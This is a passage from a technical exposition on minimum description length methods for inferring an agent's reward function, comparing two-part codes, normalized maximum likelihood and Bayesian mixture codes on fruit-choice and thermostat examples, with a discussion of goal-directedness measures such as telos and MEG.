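Some codes give short codewords to special values, such as round numbers or zero. Suppose the analyst considers indifference nine times as probable as a preference. Indicating indifference then takes 0.15 bits, and indicating a preference takes 3.32. Indifference now has the shorter total even with the ten probabilities, at 100.15 bits compared with 100.94 for the preference.

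The sender can also choose how to encode the second part of the message. In what Boullé and colleagues call the enumerative code, the sender states the number of apples and then which of the sequences with that many apples occurred. This shortens the second part from 94.27 bits to 90.68. The total with all 101 frequencies is then 97.33 bits, so the same list now leads to a preference.

### A reward with 1,000 weights

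With one parameter these differences are a few bits, but they grow with the number of parameters. Suppose an agent chooses between the goods in each of 1,000 different pairs 100 times, and takes the first good 64 times in every pair. The reward has one weight for each pair, so all the totals in the table are a thousand times larger. The reward beats indifference by 1,637 bits with the half-unit values of θ and loses by 1,219 bits with the whole values, and either margin would look overwhelming to someone who saw only that one.

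In a real record, some weights would fall close to a listed value and others far from one. The effects of the offset would then partly cancel, so moving the list by half a unit would typically change the total by less than 100 bits. Halving the spacing or doubling the range for every weight adds 1,000 bits to the statement of the reward, because those effects don't cancel.

When there are few observed choices per weight, the number format can determine whether the reward is selected, whatever the agent chose. Listing 10,000 choices between two options takes 10,000 bits without a reward. Stating 1,000 weights as 32-bit numbers takes 32,000 bits, so the reward would always be rejected. At four bits per weight, the reward takes 4,000 bits and could be selected if the agent is so predictable that the reward allows its choices to be coded in fewer than 6,000 bits. Another analyst might expect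 most weights to be zero and state only the others. If 20 weights are non-zero, the reward takes 228 bits: 10 to state how many there are, 138 to identify them and 80 to give their values.

Codes that favour zeros depend on how the analyst defines the features that the weights multiply. If a reward uses only 20 of 1,000 features and the analyst replaces all 1,000 with 1,000 mixtures of them, nearly every weight will usually become non-zero, although every state's reward stays the same. Counting weights can also mislead when many settings of the weights predict the same choices. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) therefore bases its two-part code for neural networks on the volume of settings that give nearly the same predictions.

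### Program length as the code for a reward

One might avoid grids by measuring a reward's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. This idea comes up in attempts to define when an agent has a goal. Since every policy fits some reward, a natural remedy is to limit the description complexity of the reward and of the agent's prior beliefs about the environment. An agent would then have a goal if its policy were much more complex than the reward and prior that explain it.

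As Armstrong and Mindermann argue, a policy can't be much more complex than an explanation from which a short program can compute it. One could also count computing time, since finding a good policy usually takes far more work than checking whether a goal has been reached. But then the analyst has to decide how many bits to add for a given amount of computing time.

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a measure of this kind, called telos. It compares two lengths:

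- The behaviour complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the agent's next action from its history.
- The utility complexity is the length of the shortest utility function for which the behaviour is optimal, plus a specification complexity, the number of bits needed on average to pick out this behaviour from all the others that are optimal for the same function.

The specification complexity penalizes the function that always returns 0, because specifying the actual behaviour given that function takes nearly as many bits as describing the behaviour directly. The same is true of the zero reward in a two-part code. The function's own complexity corresponds to L(R), and the specification complexity corresponds to L(actions | R).

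The telos is the behaviour complexity plus a constant C, minus the utility complexity. C is the complexity added by turning the behaviour program into a copying reward. In the post's examples, an AI that maximises paperclips has a very high telos, a pocket calculator has almost none, and humans are in between.

This measure has the same problem with policies that a program can compute. The problem doesn't arise for the post's agents because the post defines optimality using Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that no program can carry out. If a computer can run the planner, the telos is at most about C plus the planner's length, and both lengths depend on the programming language.

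The choice of language now affects which reward we infer, as the choice of grid did before. Text in an ordinary programming language takes eight bits per character, so adding the two characters ".6" takes 16 bits, and we infer indifference. If the language instead has a one-bit instruction for "twice as likely", the sender can state a probability of 2/3. The choices then take 94.50 bits, and we infer a preference.

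Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by assuming a language they call c-reasonable, in which turning a planner and a reward into one of the simple rival pairs, such as the sign-reversed one, never adds more than c bits. They leave it to intuition how small c has to be.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

According to the invariance theorem, which Grünwald describes, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same object in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant c, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for the other. The constant doesn't depend on the object, so it becomes negligible compared with a long enough record.

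When comparing two rewards, however, changing the language can shorten one program by c bits and lengthen the other by c. The theorem therefore guarantees the same selection only if the margin is larger than 2c. Even a 125-byte interpreter is 1,000 bits long, which would require a margin of more than 2,000 bits. An agent that takes the apple 64% of the time provides about 0.057 bits per choice, so it would have to make about 35,000 choices to reach that margin. For a record of 100 choices, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. If two rewards predict the same choices, the choice of language determines which one is selected, no matter how long the record is.

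### Consistency of two-part codes

The usual defence of crude codes is that they work in the long run. As Grünwald explains, for a wide variety of models any code for hypotheses makes two-part MDL consistent, provided that the code is the same for every sample size. If the true hypothesis has a finite codeword, then with probability 1 the criterion always selects it once the record is long enough. This is because the sender states the hypothesis only once, while a better fit saves bits on every choice. Poland and Hutter (2006), in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, give the exact condition for yes-or-no data: one parameter value beats another once the bits it saves on the data cover the extra length of its description.

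The number of choices needed to infer a preference depends on the code. If the agent keeps taking the apple 64% of the time, we need about 60 choices with the ten probabilities and about 560 with the 32-bit number. If the agent takes the apple 51% of the time, we need about 111,000 choices with the 32-bit number, and we would never detect the preference with the ten probabilities. This is because indifference fits the choices better than 0.55 does when the frequency is below 52.5%, and there is no listed value in between. The consistency result doesn't apply here because the true value has no codeword.

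The errors made as the record grows can also be large. Poland and Hutter add up the expected squared errors in the estimated probability over an endless record. If it takes K bits to state the true probability, the sum is at most of order K for a code that averages over all values, but it can be of order 2^K for a two-part code. For K = 10, that is about 10 compared with about 1,000. Under mild conditions on the codeword lengths, the sum for the two-part code also has a small bound.

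Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, show how to design good codes. For each hypothesis on the list, they add two quantities: the extra bits per observation it uses compared with the true distribution, and the length of its codeword divided by n. The smallest sum, called the index of resolvability, limits both the redundancy of the code and the rate at which the estimates approach the truth. *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* (2023) concludes that, in practice, a good estimator needs a two-part code with small redundancy.

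Suppose the true probability of an apple is 0.64 and n is 100. The index is then 0.034 bits per choice for the ten probabilities, 0.041 for the half-unit values of θ, 0.067 for the 101 frequencies and 0.320 for the 32-bit number. This is a good reason not to use the 32-bit number, but which of the first two codes has the lower index depends on the agent. At a true probability of 0.99, the index is 0.069 for the ten probabilities and 0.040 for the half-unit values. The analyst doesn't know the true probability in advance, and can't use a bound on average error to determine whether a particular record shows a preference.

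The theory has other limits. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* improves Barron and Cover's results but notes that the bound based on the index is unsatisfactory for parametric models, which include most reward classes. *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions* points out that Barron and Cover assume from the start that description length is the right measure of complexity. Their results therefore can't justify it.

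### Codes that change with the sample size

Consistency can fail completely if the code may depend on n, the number of observed choices. Grünwald shows this with Markov chains, and it also happens with rewards. Suppose that for each n the analyst lists only the 2^n rewards that each copy one possible record of n choices, and gives each a codeword of n bits. Since the codewords are equally long, the criterion selects the reward that fits best, which is the one that reproduces the record perfectly. However large n is, this reward doesn't help predict the next choice. A code that stays the same for all n prevents this, because rewards that copy longer records need longer codewords, while a simple preference keeps its codeword.

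Some codes that depend on n should be allowed, because the best spacing shrinks as 1/√n. *Improved MDL Estimators Using Fiber Bundle of Local Exponential Families* lets the list of hypotheses change with n and multiplies the code length of each hypothesis by a factor α. *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* explains that a factor above 1 makes the estimates more stable. For the list of copying rewards, the index of resolvability never falls below one bit per choice, so the bound gives no guarantee for that code.

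### Checking how much depends on the code

A user can test an inference by repeating it with several defensible codes. For the fruit data, one could try three spacings and two ranges, with and without zero on the list. The table gives the total length in bits when the sender states a value of θ.

| Spacing | Zero on the list | Range −4 to 4 | Range −8 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 98.77 | 99.77 |
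| 0.5 | yes | 98.45 | 99.41 |
| 1 | no | 97.36 | 98.36 |
| 1 | yes | 100.30 | 101.22 |
| 2 | no | 99.13 | 100.13 |
| 2 | yes | 102.32 | 103.17 |

Seven totals are below 100 bits and five are above. Unless the analyst has a reason to use one of these codes over the others, they can't determine from 64 apples out of 100 whether the agent prefers apples.

When the same twelve codes are applied to other records, all of them lead to indifference if the agent takes 50 to 60 apples, and all lead to a preference if it takes 73 or more. The codes disagree from 61 to 72 apples, mostly because of the two lists in the bottom row, whose smallest positive value is 2. Without these two lists, the codes disagree only from 61 to 64 apples, which still includes the actual record.

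For a reward with many weights, it is enough to halve and double the spacing of all weights together, then repeat the comparison in different coordinates and with a code that favours zeros. If the margin changes sign in any of these runs, the user should report both rewards and the code that selects each.

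## Normalized maximum likelihood for a class of rewards

The twelve codes give different results for 64 apples because each list of values suits some records better than others. Ideally, the sender would do without a list and encode every record with the reward that fits it best. For 64 apples this reward is θ = 0.575, and the choices take 94.27 bits. For 80 apples it is θ = 1.386, and they take 72.19 bits. For 100 apples, θ grows without limit and the code length approaches zero.

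No code has all these lengths. In *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006) explain that the receiver would need the best-fitting value to decode the message, but that value depends on data the receiver hasn't decoded yet. The Kraft inequality leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are only two offers. The record of two apples has probability 1 under its own best reward, and so does the record of two pears. Indifference fits the two mixed records best and gives each a probability of 1/4. The four probabilities add up to 2.5, but the inequality allows a total of at most 1.

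The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code divides each of these probabilities by their sum:

$$P_{\text{NML}}(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \hat\theta(x))}{\sum_y P(y \mid \hat\theta(y))}.$$

Here x is the observed record, θ̂(x) is the reward that fits it best, and y runs over every record the agent could have produced. With two offers, the NML probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Every codeword is log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits longer than in the impossible code that uses the best-fitting reward for each record.

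### The smallest worst-case regret

The regret of a code on a record is the number of bits it uses beyond those of the best-fitting reward in the class:

$$\text{regret}(Q, x) = -\log_2 Q(x) + \log_2 P(x \mid \hat\theta(x)).$$

NML has the same regret on every record, the base-2 logarithm of the sum in its denominator. Yuri Shtarkov proved that no other code for the class has a worst-case regret this small, provided the sum is finite. Grünwald gives a short proof. The NML probabilities add up to 1, and those of any other code add up to at most 1, so any other code must give at least one record a lower probability than NML does. Its regret on that record is larger than NML's, and therefore so is its worst-case regret.

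The constant regret is the parametric complexity of the class. The total code length of a record is then

$$-\log_2 P(x \mid \hat\theta(x)) + \log_2 \sum_y P(y \mid \hat\theta(y)),$$

and refined MDL selects the class for which this total is smallest. A class that fits many different records well has a large sum and a long code. The sender never states θ, so there is no spacing or offset to choose.

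### The code for 100 choices

With 100 offers there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, but the best fit depends only on the number of apples. One can therefore group the records and add up 101 terms:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{100} \binom{100}{k} \left(\frac{k}{100}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{100-k}{100}\right)^{100-k} \approx 13.21.$$

The parametric complexity is log₂ 13.21, or 3.72 bits, so the record with 64 apples takes 94.27 + 3.72 = 97.99 bits. Indifference is a class with a single member, so its sum is 1, its complexity is zero and its total is still 100 bits. We infer a preference for apples because that total is 2.01 bits longer. We would also infer a preference from any other record with at least 62 apples or at least 62 pears.

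This margin is small. If the agent tossed a fair coin at each offer, the general bound on lucky savings allows a margin this large in up to a quarter of all records. (The actual frequency is about 1 in 150.)

The list of ten probabilities from the previous section takes 97.62 bits for the same record, fewer than NML takes. This is consistent with Shtarkov's result, which concerns only the worst record. The next table gives the regret, in bits, of four codes on four records.

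| Apples | NML | Ten probabilities | Sixteen values of θ | All 101 frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.72 | 4.05 | 8.46 | 6.66 |
| 64 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 4.10 | 6.66 |
| 80 | 3.72 | 4.33 | 4.15 | 6.66 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 10.72 | 4.08 | 6.66 |

The ten probabilities do well at 64 apples because 0.65 is on the list. At 100 apples the nearest value is 0.95, and the regret is 10.72 bits. An analyst who is sure that no agent will be that consistent may still reasonably prefer the ten probabilities, because NML assigns 15% of its total probability to records with only one kind of fruit, which such an analyst never expects to see.

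The last column shows where the savings come from. A code that states the exact frequency also has constant regret, but it uses only 13% of the probability available to it, and the rest goes to codewords that the sender never uses. Spreading the unused 87% over the possible records in proportion to their probabilities shortens every message by 2.93 bits and gives the NML code. *Minimum description length revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2020) shows more generally that two-part codes approximate a form of NML, with the leftover probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs.

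### Complexity is not a parameter count

Classes with the same number of parameters can have very different sums. Suppose a class contains only agents that like apples at least as much as pears, so θ is at least 0. Records with 50 or more apples fit as well as before. For records with fewer apples, the best fit is indifference (θ = 0), and together these records add only 0.46 to the sum. The complexity falls to 2.83 bits, and the total for the observed record falls to 97.10 bits. The table gives the complexity of several classes for 100 offers.

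| Class of rewards | Adjustable numbers | Sum | Complexity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple first or pear first, with ε fixed at 0.1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| θ ≥ 0 | 1 | 7.11 | 2.83 |
| θ between −4 and 4 | 1 | 11.39 | 3.51 |
| Any θ | 1 | 13.21 | 3.72 |
| One θ for odd offers, another for even offers | 2 | 91.07 | 6.51 |
| A separate θ for each offer | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |

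The second class has two members, and 100 choices are almost always enough to tell them apart, so its complexity is the logarithm of 2. For continuous classes, the sum is similarly a rough count of distinguishable values.

The last class contains all the copying rewards. It fits every record perfectly, but its complexity is 100 bits, so it explains nothing. The analyst could avoid this penalty by listing each copying reward as a class of its own. Each such class would have zero complexity, and one of them would encode the record in 0 bits. Grünwald describes the same failure for Markov chains and solves it by adding the code length of the class's position in the list, which turns this extreme case back into a two-part code.

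Two psychological models of the perceived strength of a stimulus are a well-known example of unequal complexity. In Stevens' model, the response to a stimulus of intensity x is axᵇ plus noise. In Fechner's model, it is a ln(x + b) plus noise. Both have two parameters, a and b. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000), whose experiment Grünwald reports, generated many samples of four data points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model still fitted better in 67% of the samples.

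Stevens' model can fit noise more closely than Fechner's because its curve bends downwards when b is below 1 and upwards when b is above 1, whereas Fechner's curve, when a is positive, can only bend downwards. A criterion that only counts parameters, such as BIC, penalises the two models equally, so it selects whichever fits better, which here is usually the wrong one. NML penalises Stevens' model more. Economists use power and logarithmic formulas for the utility of money, so the same problem can arise when an analyst compares two reward classes.

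### The large-sample formula

For regular classes with k parameters and n choices, the complexity is approximately

$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \log_2 \int \sqrt{|I(\theta)|}\, d\theta,$$

where |I(θ)| is again the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Rissanen derived this expression in 1996. The first term depends only on the number of parameters and the number of choices. The second, which matters mainly for short records, depends on the form of the reward, the choice rule and the range of the parameters.

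In the fruit example the integral is π, and the formula gives 2.00 + 1.65 = 3.65 bits, close to the exact 3.72. (The constant in Grünwald's tutorial would give 0.65 bits, because it uses p(1 − p) as the Fisher information for a probability p instead of 1/(p(1 − p)).) The spacing with the smallest average loss gave a similar penalty of 3.90 bits. According to Grünwald, the smallest worst-case regret of any two-part code exceeds this formula by a bounded amount, which goes to zero as the number of parameters grows. A well-designed grid is therefore a good substitute for NML when the reward has many parameters, but in practice people use much cruder grids.

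The penalty is the same whether the analyst describes the reward by θ, by the probability of an apple or by the odds. The exact sum stays the same because relabelling the members of a class doesn't change which member fits a record best or how well it fits. In the formula, moving from θ to p multiplies √I by |dθ/dp| and the length of each small step by |dp/dθ|, so their product stays the same. In the fruit example the integral is π in either coordinate. By contrast, replacing equally spaced values of θ with equally spaced probabilities changed the crude code by 2.71 bits and reversed the inference.

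Changing the choice rule can change the complexity, because the new rule may give the class a different set of action probabilities. But with two fruits, an ε-greedy class that allows any ε up to one half and both rankings produces the same set of probabilities as softmax with any θ, so both classes have a complexity of 3.72 bits.

### Fitting every possible record

The sum is hard to compute except in such small examples. It requires finding the best-fitting reward for every record the agent could have produced, not only the one it did. In a sequential problem, finding each best fit means solving the decision process many times.

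When records with the same counts have the same best fit, the sum needs only one fit for each set of counts. This reduced 2¹⁰⁰ fits to 101. If different states have separate parameters, the sum is also a product with one factor per state. For the 1,000 pairs of goods in the previous section, the complexity is therefore 1,000 times 3.72 bits, and the code using the reward is 2,008 bits shorter than the code assuming indifference. For choices among more than two options, Myung and colleagues use a method by Petri Kontkanen and others that divides the options into two groups and combines tables of smaller sums. With three fruits and 100 choices, the sum is 113.21, so the complexity is 6.82 bits.

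They apply this to human behaviour. People learned six ways of dividing objects into categories, and their errors gave six learning curves. Psychologists wanted to know which curves were really the same. Keeping all six separate necessarily gives the best fit, with a lack of fit of 14,518 nats, but has a complexity of 343 nats. Merging the third, fourth and fifth curves worsens the fit by 79 nats and lowers the complexity by 106, giving the shortest total description length of the groupings they list. An analyst could use the same comparison to decide whether several agents share one reward.

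Counting helps much less when a single reward determines the choices in many states. With ten states, two actions and ten visits to each state, there are 11¹⁰ combinations of counts, or about 26 billion, and each may require its own fit.

Random sampling can replace the full sum, but sampling every record with equal probability usually gives too low an estimate. Suppose the analyst draws records by tossing a fair coin for each choice, averages their best-fit probabilities and multiplies by 2¹⁰⁰. About 99.8% of the draws will contain between 35 and 65 apples, yet those records contribute only a fifth of the sum. With a sample of 1,000, the estimate will usually be around 3 instead of 13.2. A better method first draws a reward from across the whole class, then draws a record from that reward and weights it to correct for the unequal chances, though each draw still needs a fit.

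The large-sample formula avoids the fits, but Myung and colleagues list its main conditions: the best-fitting parameters must stay away from the edge of their range, the Fisher information must be continuous, and its integral must be finite. For the class with θ ≥ 0, many records have their best fit at the edge, and the formula gives 2.65 bits instead of 2.83. Under an ε-greedy rule with fixed ε, it fails for the same reason as the formula for the best spacing.

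The formula also requires far fewer parameters than choices. When each of 100 offers has its own θ, the formula gives a complexity of 32.6 bits, but the correct value is 100 bits. An analyst who trusted the formula would wrongly conclude that the copying rewards had compressed the record to about a third of its length.

### Alternatives to the observed record

The agent in the fruit example gets the same offers whatever it does. Usually an agent's actions affect which states it visits, so the analyst has to decide which records belong in the sum.

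One option is to hold the visited states fixed and sum over all sequences of actions in those states. *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (Pandey and Dukkipati, 2012) does this for classification. In its example, the sender and receiver both have gene measurements from 38 leukemia patients, and the sender transmits only which of two types of leukemia each patient has. Listing the types takes 38 bits, while the NML code with the most informative gene takes 8.35 nats, or about 12 bits. For rewards, the visited states correspond to the gene measurements and the actions correspond to the leukemia types.

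The analogy isn't perfect, because a patient's diagnosis doesn't determine the next patient's genes, whereas a move affects which cell is visited next. In a grid world where every move succeeds, the list of visited cells reveals every move, so a receiver who had that list would need no message. Most of the sequences in the sum also could not have produced that list.

The other option is to sum over whole trajectories of states and actions. The receiver then learns each new state only after decoding the action before it. Suppose an agent reaches a fruit stall by chance in one run out of four and a dead end in the other three. It makes 100 choices at the stall and none at the dead end. If the visited states are fixed, the sum is 13.21 at the stall and 1 at the dead end, so the complexity is 3.72 bits and zero, respectively. If the sum covers whole trajectories, it is 0.25 × 13.21 + 0.75 = 4.05,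 so the complexity is 2.02 bits wherever the agent ends up.

The second option matches how the data arise, and it makes the complexity a property of the reward class and the environment rather than of the particular run. But it requires transition probabilities for states the agent never visited, and the best-fitting reward for everything it might have done there. Fixing the visited states requires neither, so it is often the only feasible option.

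The complexity also depends on the rule for ending the experiment. Myung and colleagues point out that after seven heads in ten tosses, one can't compute it without knowing whether the plan was to stop after ten tosses or after seven heads. Wallace and Dowe object to this, since many statisticians hold that stopping plans should not affect the conclusions drawn from the data. Myung and colleagues report Grünwald's reply that, for data sent one item at a time, it isn't obvious that the stopping rule should be irrelevant.

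### When the complexity is infinite

The complexity is finite when the set of actions is finite and the number of choices is fixed, because the sum has finitely many terms and none is larger than 1. This remains true even if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Allowing any θ adds just 0.21 bits to the complexity of the class with θ between −4 and 4.

If the number of choices isn't fixed, this argument fails. Suppose the experiment ends when the agent takes its 64th apple. An agent that strongly prefers pears may need millions of offers, and a record can be arbitrarily long. The records with exactly m choices contribute about 3.2/m to the sum when m is large, and these contributions add up to infinity. The analyst can prevent this by also setting a maximum number of offers.

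Continuous actions cause the same problem even with a fixed number of choices. Suppose an agent sets a thermostat n = 100 times. Its reward falls with the square of the distance from a preferred temperature θ, so under a softmax rule its settings follow a normal distribution around θ. Let the standard deviation σ be one degree. The sum is now an integral, and Grünwald gives its value over all records whose average lies in a given interval. That value is the interval's width times √n/(√(2π)σ), or 3.99 per degree here. Over all temperatures the integral is infinite, so the NML code doesn't exist.

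Several modifications give finite code lengths. The table shows the resulting regret in bits for a record that averages 21 degrees and for one that averages 35.

| Repair | Average of 21° | Average of 35° |
|---|---|---|
| Range fixed at 10° to 30° | 6.32 | no codeword |
| Range fixed at 0° to 40° | 7.32 | 7.32 |
| Range stated first, centred on 0° | 13.64 | 15.17 |
| Range stated first, centred on 20° | 5.00 | 12.00 |
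| Luckiness function centred on 20° | 5.67 | 12.13 |

The simplest fix is to restrict the range. Grünwald and Roos consider this unsatisfactory because it is unclear where to put the boundaries. Doubling the range adds one bit, as it did for a crude grid.

The sender can instead state the range as part of the message. In Grünwald's version, the range runs from −K to K, where K is a power of 2. The sender encodes the exponent of K with a code for whole numbers, then uses NML within the range. This makes the regret finite for every average, but the regret depends on where zero is. Measuring from 20 degrees instead of 0 shortens the code for the first record by 8.64 bits.

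A luckiness function v(θ) is a more general repair. It gives each parameter value a non-negative weight, and the code becomes

$$P_v(x) = \frac{\max_\theta P(x \mid \theta)\, v(\theta)}{\sum_y \max_\theta P(y \mid \theta)\, v(\theta)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous actions. The name reflects the fact that the code is short if the data happen to favour values with large weights. Constant weights give the original NML code. The weights in the table follow a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Unlike a prior, v doesn't need to have a finite total, but it must make the denominator finite. Grünwald and Roos prefer luckiness functions to fixed boundaries, and a gradual decline is easier to defend than a sudden cut at 30 degrees. The analyst must still choose the centre and the width, though, and the code no longer treats all rewards in the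 class equally.

Conditional NML needs neither a range nor a set of weights. The analyst sets aside the first setting, or the first few, and normalises only over possible continuations. In the thermostat example, one setting is enough to make the integral finite, since records far from that setting now fit badly. Grünwald and Roos describe the same method for codes that average over a class. They encode the initial observations in the same way for every class, so those observations can't affect the comparison directly. The result may still depend on which observations come first and how many the analyst sets aside. If the first setting was an accident, it distorts the code for the rest. All the classes being compared must also use the same initial observations, even those whose complexity would be finite without them.

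### Maximising fit without a complexity term

Some measures of goal-directed behaviour keep the first term of the NML code length and omit the second. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function (their term for a reward function) than by assuming that it acts at random. The predictions come from a softmax rule with an adjustable rationality parameter β. For a policy π that makes one decision with m possible actions,

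$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{m}\right].$$

In their example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The best prediction uses the same probabilities, and MEG is 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. If the utility function is unknown, MEG is defined as the largest value over a class of utility functions.

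When each offer in the fruit record counts as a separate decision, MEG is 0.057 bits per choice, or 5.73 bits in total. This is how much the best-fitting preference saves before any deduction for finding it. The NML code subtracts the complexity, which leaves a saving of 2.01 bits.

The deduction matters because MEG defined this way can't be negative. MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over observed trajectories gives an unbiased estimate of a policy's MEG, which is true for a fixed β, but choosing β to fit the same trajectories biases the estimate upwards. For example, an agent that chooses fruit by tossing a coin has a true MEG of zero, but fitting β to 100 of its choices gives a total apparent saving of 0.72 bits on average. For a class of fixed size, the error per choice approaches zero as the number of observed choices grows, and there is no error if the analyst knows the policy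 exactly.

A larger class of utility functions is a more serious problem, because adding members to a class can raise the maximum score but never lower it. With a separate utility for each offer, the fruit record would reach the highest possible score, 100 bits, and so would every other record. Under NML the complexity of this class is also 100 bits, so subtracting it would leave a score of zero. Pandey and Dukkipati find the same problem in minimax entropy, an older rule for choosing features. They show that it amounts to NML with all classes assumed equally complex, and that when one feature set contains another, it always selects the larger one.

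MacDermott and colleagues note that, with a flexible enough class, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. To address this, they define utility over variables other than the actions, such as the states of the environment. They mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative but don't use one.

Their remedy works if many different actions lead to the same states. In their grid-world experiment, a neural network with 256 hidden units defines the utility of each state. As ε-greedy agents act more randomly, the highest score over this class falls towards zero, so the class can't make random movement look purposeful. It can still make a goal look narrower than it is. When the experimenters enlarge the goal area, MEG for the true reward falls because the goal is easier to reach, but the maximum over the class stays high. The agent always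 walks to the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true reward does.

If each sequence of actions leads to a different state, leaving the actions out of the utility function changes nothing. For a program that writes text, the text written so far is such a state, and a utility function over these states can encode any document. A complexity term would reflect this flexibility, but computing it exactly for a neural network would require fitting the network to every possible record.

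## Bayesian mixtures and sequential codes

Computing the NML code means finding the best-fitting reward for every record the agent could have produced. A Bayesian mixture code needs only the record that it did produce. Before seeing any data, the sender and receiver agree on a weight w(R) for each reward function R in the class, with all weights adding up to 1. The code then uses the weighted average of the probabilities that these rewards give to the record x:

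$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_R w(R)\, P(x \mid R).$$

If the class has a continuous parameter, the weights become a prior density and the sum becomes an integral, but the sender still does not specify a reward.

### Never longer than the two-part code

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. For a countable set of rewards, it follows that for every R in the set

$$P_{\text{mix}}(x) \ge w(R)\,P(x \mid R), \quad\text{so}\quad -\log_2 P_{\text{mix}}(x) \le -\log_2 w(R) - \log_2 P(x \mid R).$$

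The right-hand side is the length of a two-part message that names R. The relation holds for every R, including the one that makes this message shortest.

With the list of ten probabilities, the two-part code took 97.62 bits for 64 apples and 36 pears, and the mixture of the same ten takes 97.30. The mixture is shorter because it includes the probability that 0.55 and 0.75 also give the record, while the two-part code uses only 0.65. The saving grows when many listed values fit almost equally well. With all 101 frequencies, it is 3.58 bits, and the total drops from 100.93 to 97.35. With 2³² equally spaced probabilities, the total drops from 126.27 to 97.33. A finer grid therefore barely changes the length of the mixture code, so the analyst has to choose the weights but not a precision.

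### Jeffreys prior

As the grid gets finer, equal weights on the probabilities approach a uniform prior on the probability of an apple. The integral then has a simple form. A record with k apples in n choices has probability

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}},$$

which gives 97.33 bits for the fruit record, the same as the enumerative code.

A prior that is uniform in the probability isn't uniform in θ, so equal weights still depend on the coordinates. Jeffreys prior avoids this by making the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

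$$w_J(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{|I(\theta)|}}{\int \sqrt{|I(\theta')|}\,d\theta'}.$$

The mixture weights each region of the class in proportion to the number of distinguishable rewards in it. In the fruit example, half the weight goes to rewards between θ = −1.76 and θ = 1.76. The resulting code takes 97.92 bits, only 0.07 fewer than NML.

The two lengths are close because of a general result. Grünwald and Roos give the large-sample regret of a mixture code with prior density w and k parameters. In bits, it is

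$$\frac{k}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\log_2|I(\hat\theta)| - \log_2 w(\hat\theta).$$

With the Jeffreys prior, the Fisher information at θ̂ cancels, leaving the formula for the NML complexity. The regret is then nearly the same on every record if the best-fitting parameter stays away from the edges of its range. The table gives exact regrets in bits for 100 choices.

| Apples | NML | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior on the probability |
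|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.01 |
| 64 | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.07 |
| 80 | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 4.15 | 6.66 |

When all 100 choices are apples, the best-fitting θ is infinite, and the mixture with Jeffreys prior uses 0.43 bits more than NML. This gap approaches half a bit as n grows, and it adds up across parameters. If an agent chooses 100 times from each of 1,000 pairs of goods and always takes the same good from a given pair, the mixture's code is 426 bits longer than NML's.

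The approximation is also rough for very short records. After two offers, NML gives two apples a probability of 0.4, while the mixture gives them 0.375. For classes like this one, Grünwald and Roos report a remedy by Watanabe and Roos (2015), who move slightly more weight towards the edges by an amount that depends on n. For 100 choices, this change lowers the largest regret from 4.15 to 3.82 bits.

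The remedy gives up a practical advantage of a fixed prior, which can be used without knowing in advance how many choices there will be. NML probabilities change with the planned number of offers. With three planned offers instead of two, the NML probability that the first two choices are apples falls from 0.4 to 0.397, while under a fixed prior it stays at 0.375. The mixture code also remains finite if the experiment is planned to end at the 64th apple, even though the NML complexity is then infinite.

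### What the prior can still change

The user can choose a prior other than Jeffreys. Under a normal prior on θ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the fruit record takes 96.79 bits and we infer a preference for apples. With a standard deviation of 20, it takes 100.85 bits and we infer indifference. The inference changes at a standard deviation of about 11. The wide prior is less cautious than it may look, because it puts 84% of its weight on agents that choose the same fruit at least 98% of the time. These agents predict the record very badly.

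The mixture removes the grid's spacing and offset but not its range. The Jeffreys prior gives a default range, but this default is meant to keep the regret even, not to reflect knowledge of how strongly agents usually prefer apples.

### Goals against reflexes

Orseau and colleagues use mixture codes to decide whether a system is an agent pursuing a goal or a device that reacts to its surroundings. Both explanations assign a probability to the moves of a triangle in a grid world with four balloons.

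On the agent side, a goal u and an error rate ε determine the probability of each move. The ε-greedy rule counts only whether a move was one of the best for that goal, so the average over ε has a closed form. Suppose that T₊ of the T moves were best moves. With a uniform prior on ε from 0 to 1,

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{T_+}\,\varepsilon^{\,T-T_+}\,d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_+}}.$$

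This is the same expression as for the fruit with a uniform prior. The remaining factors divide the probability among tied best moves and among the other moves. In the earlier example, nine of the ten moves were the single best move for the red balloon. The ten moves take 6.27 bits with ε fixed at 0.1 and 8.37 bits when averaging over ε, so not knowing the error rate adds 2.10 bits. The agent mixture then averages over the four goals, each with weight 1/4.

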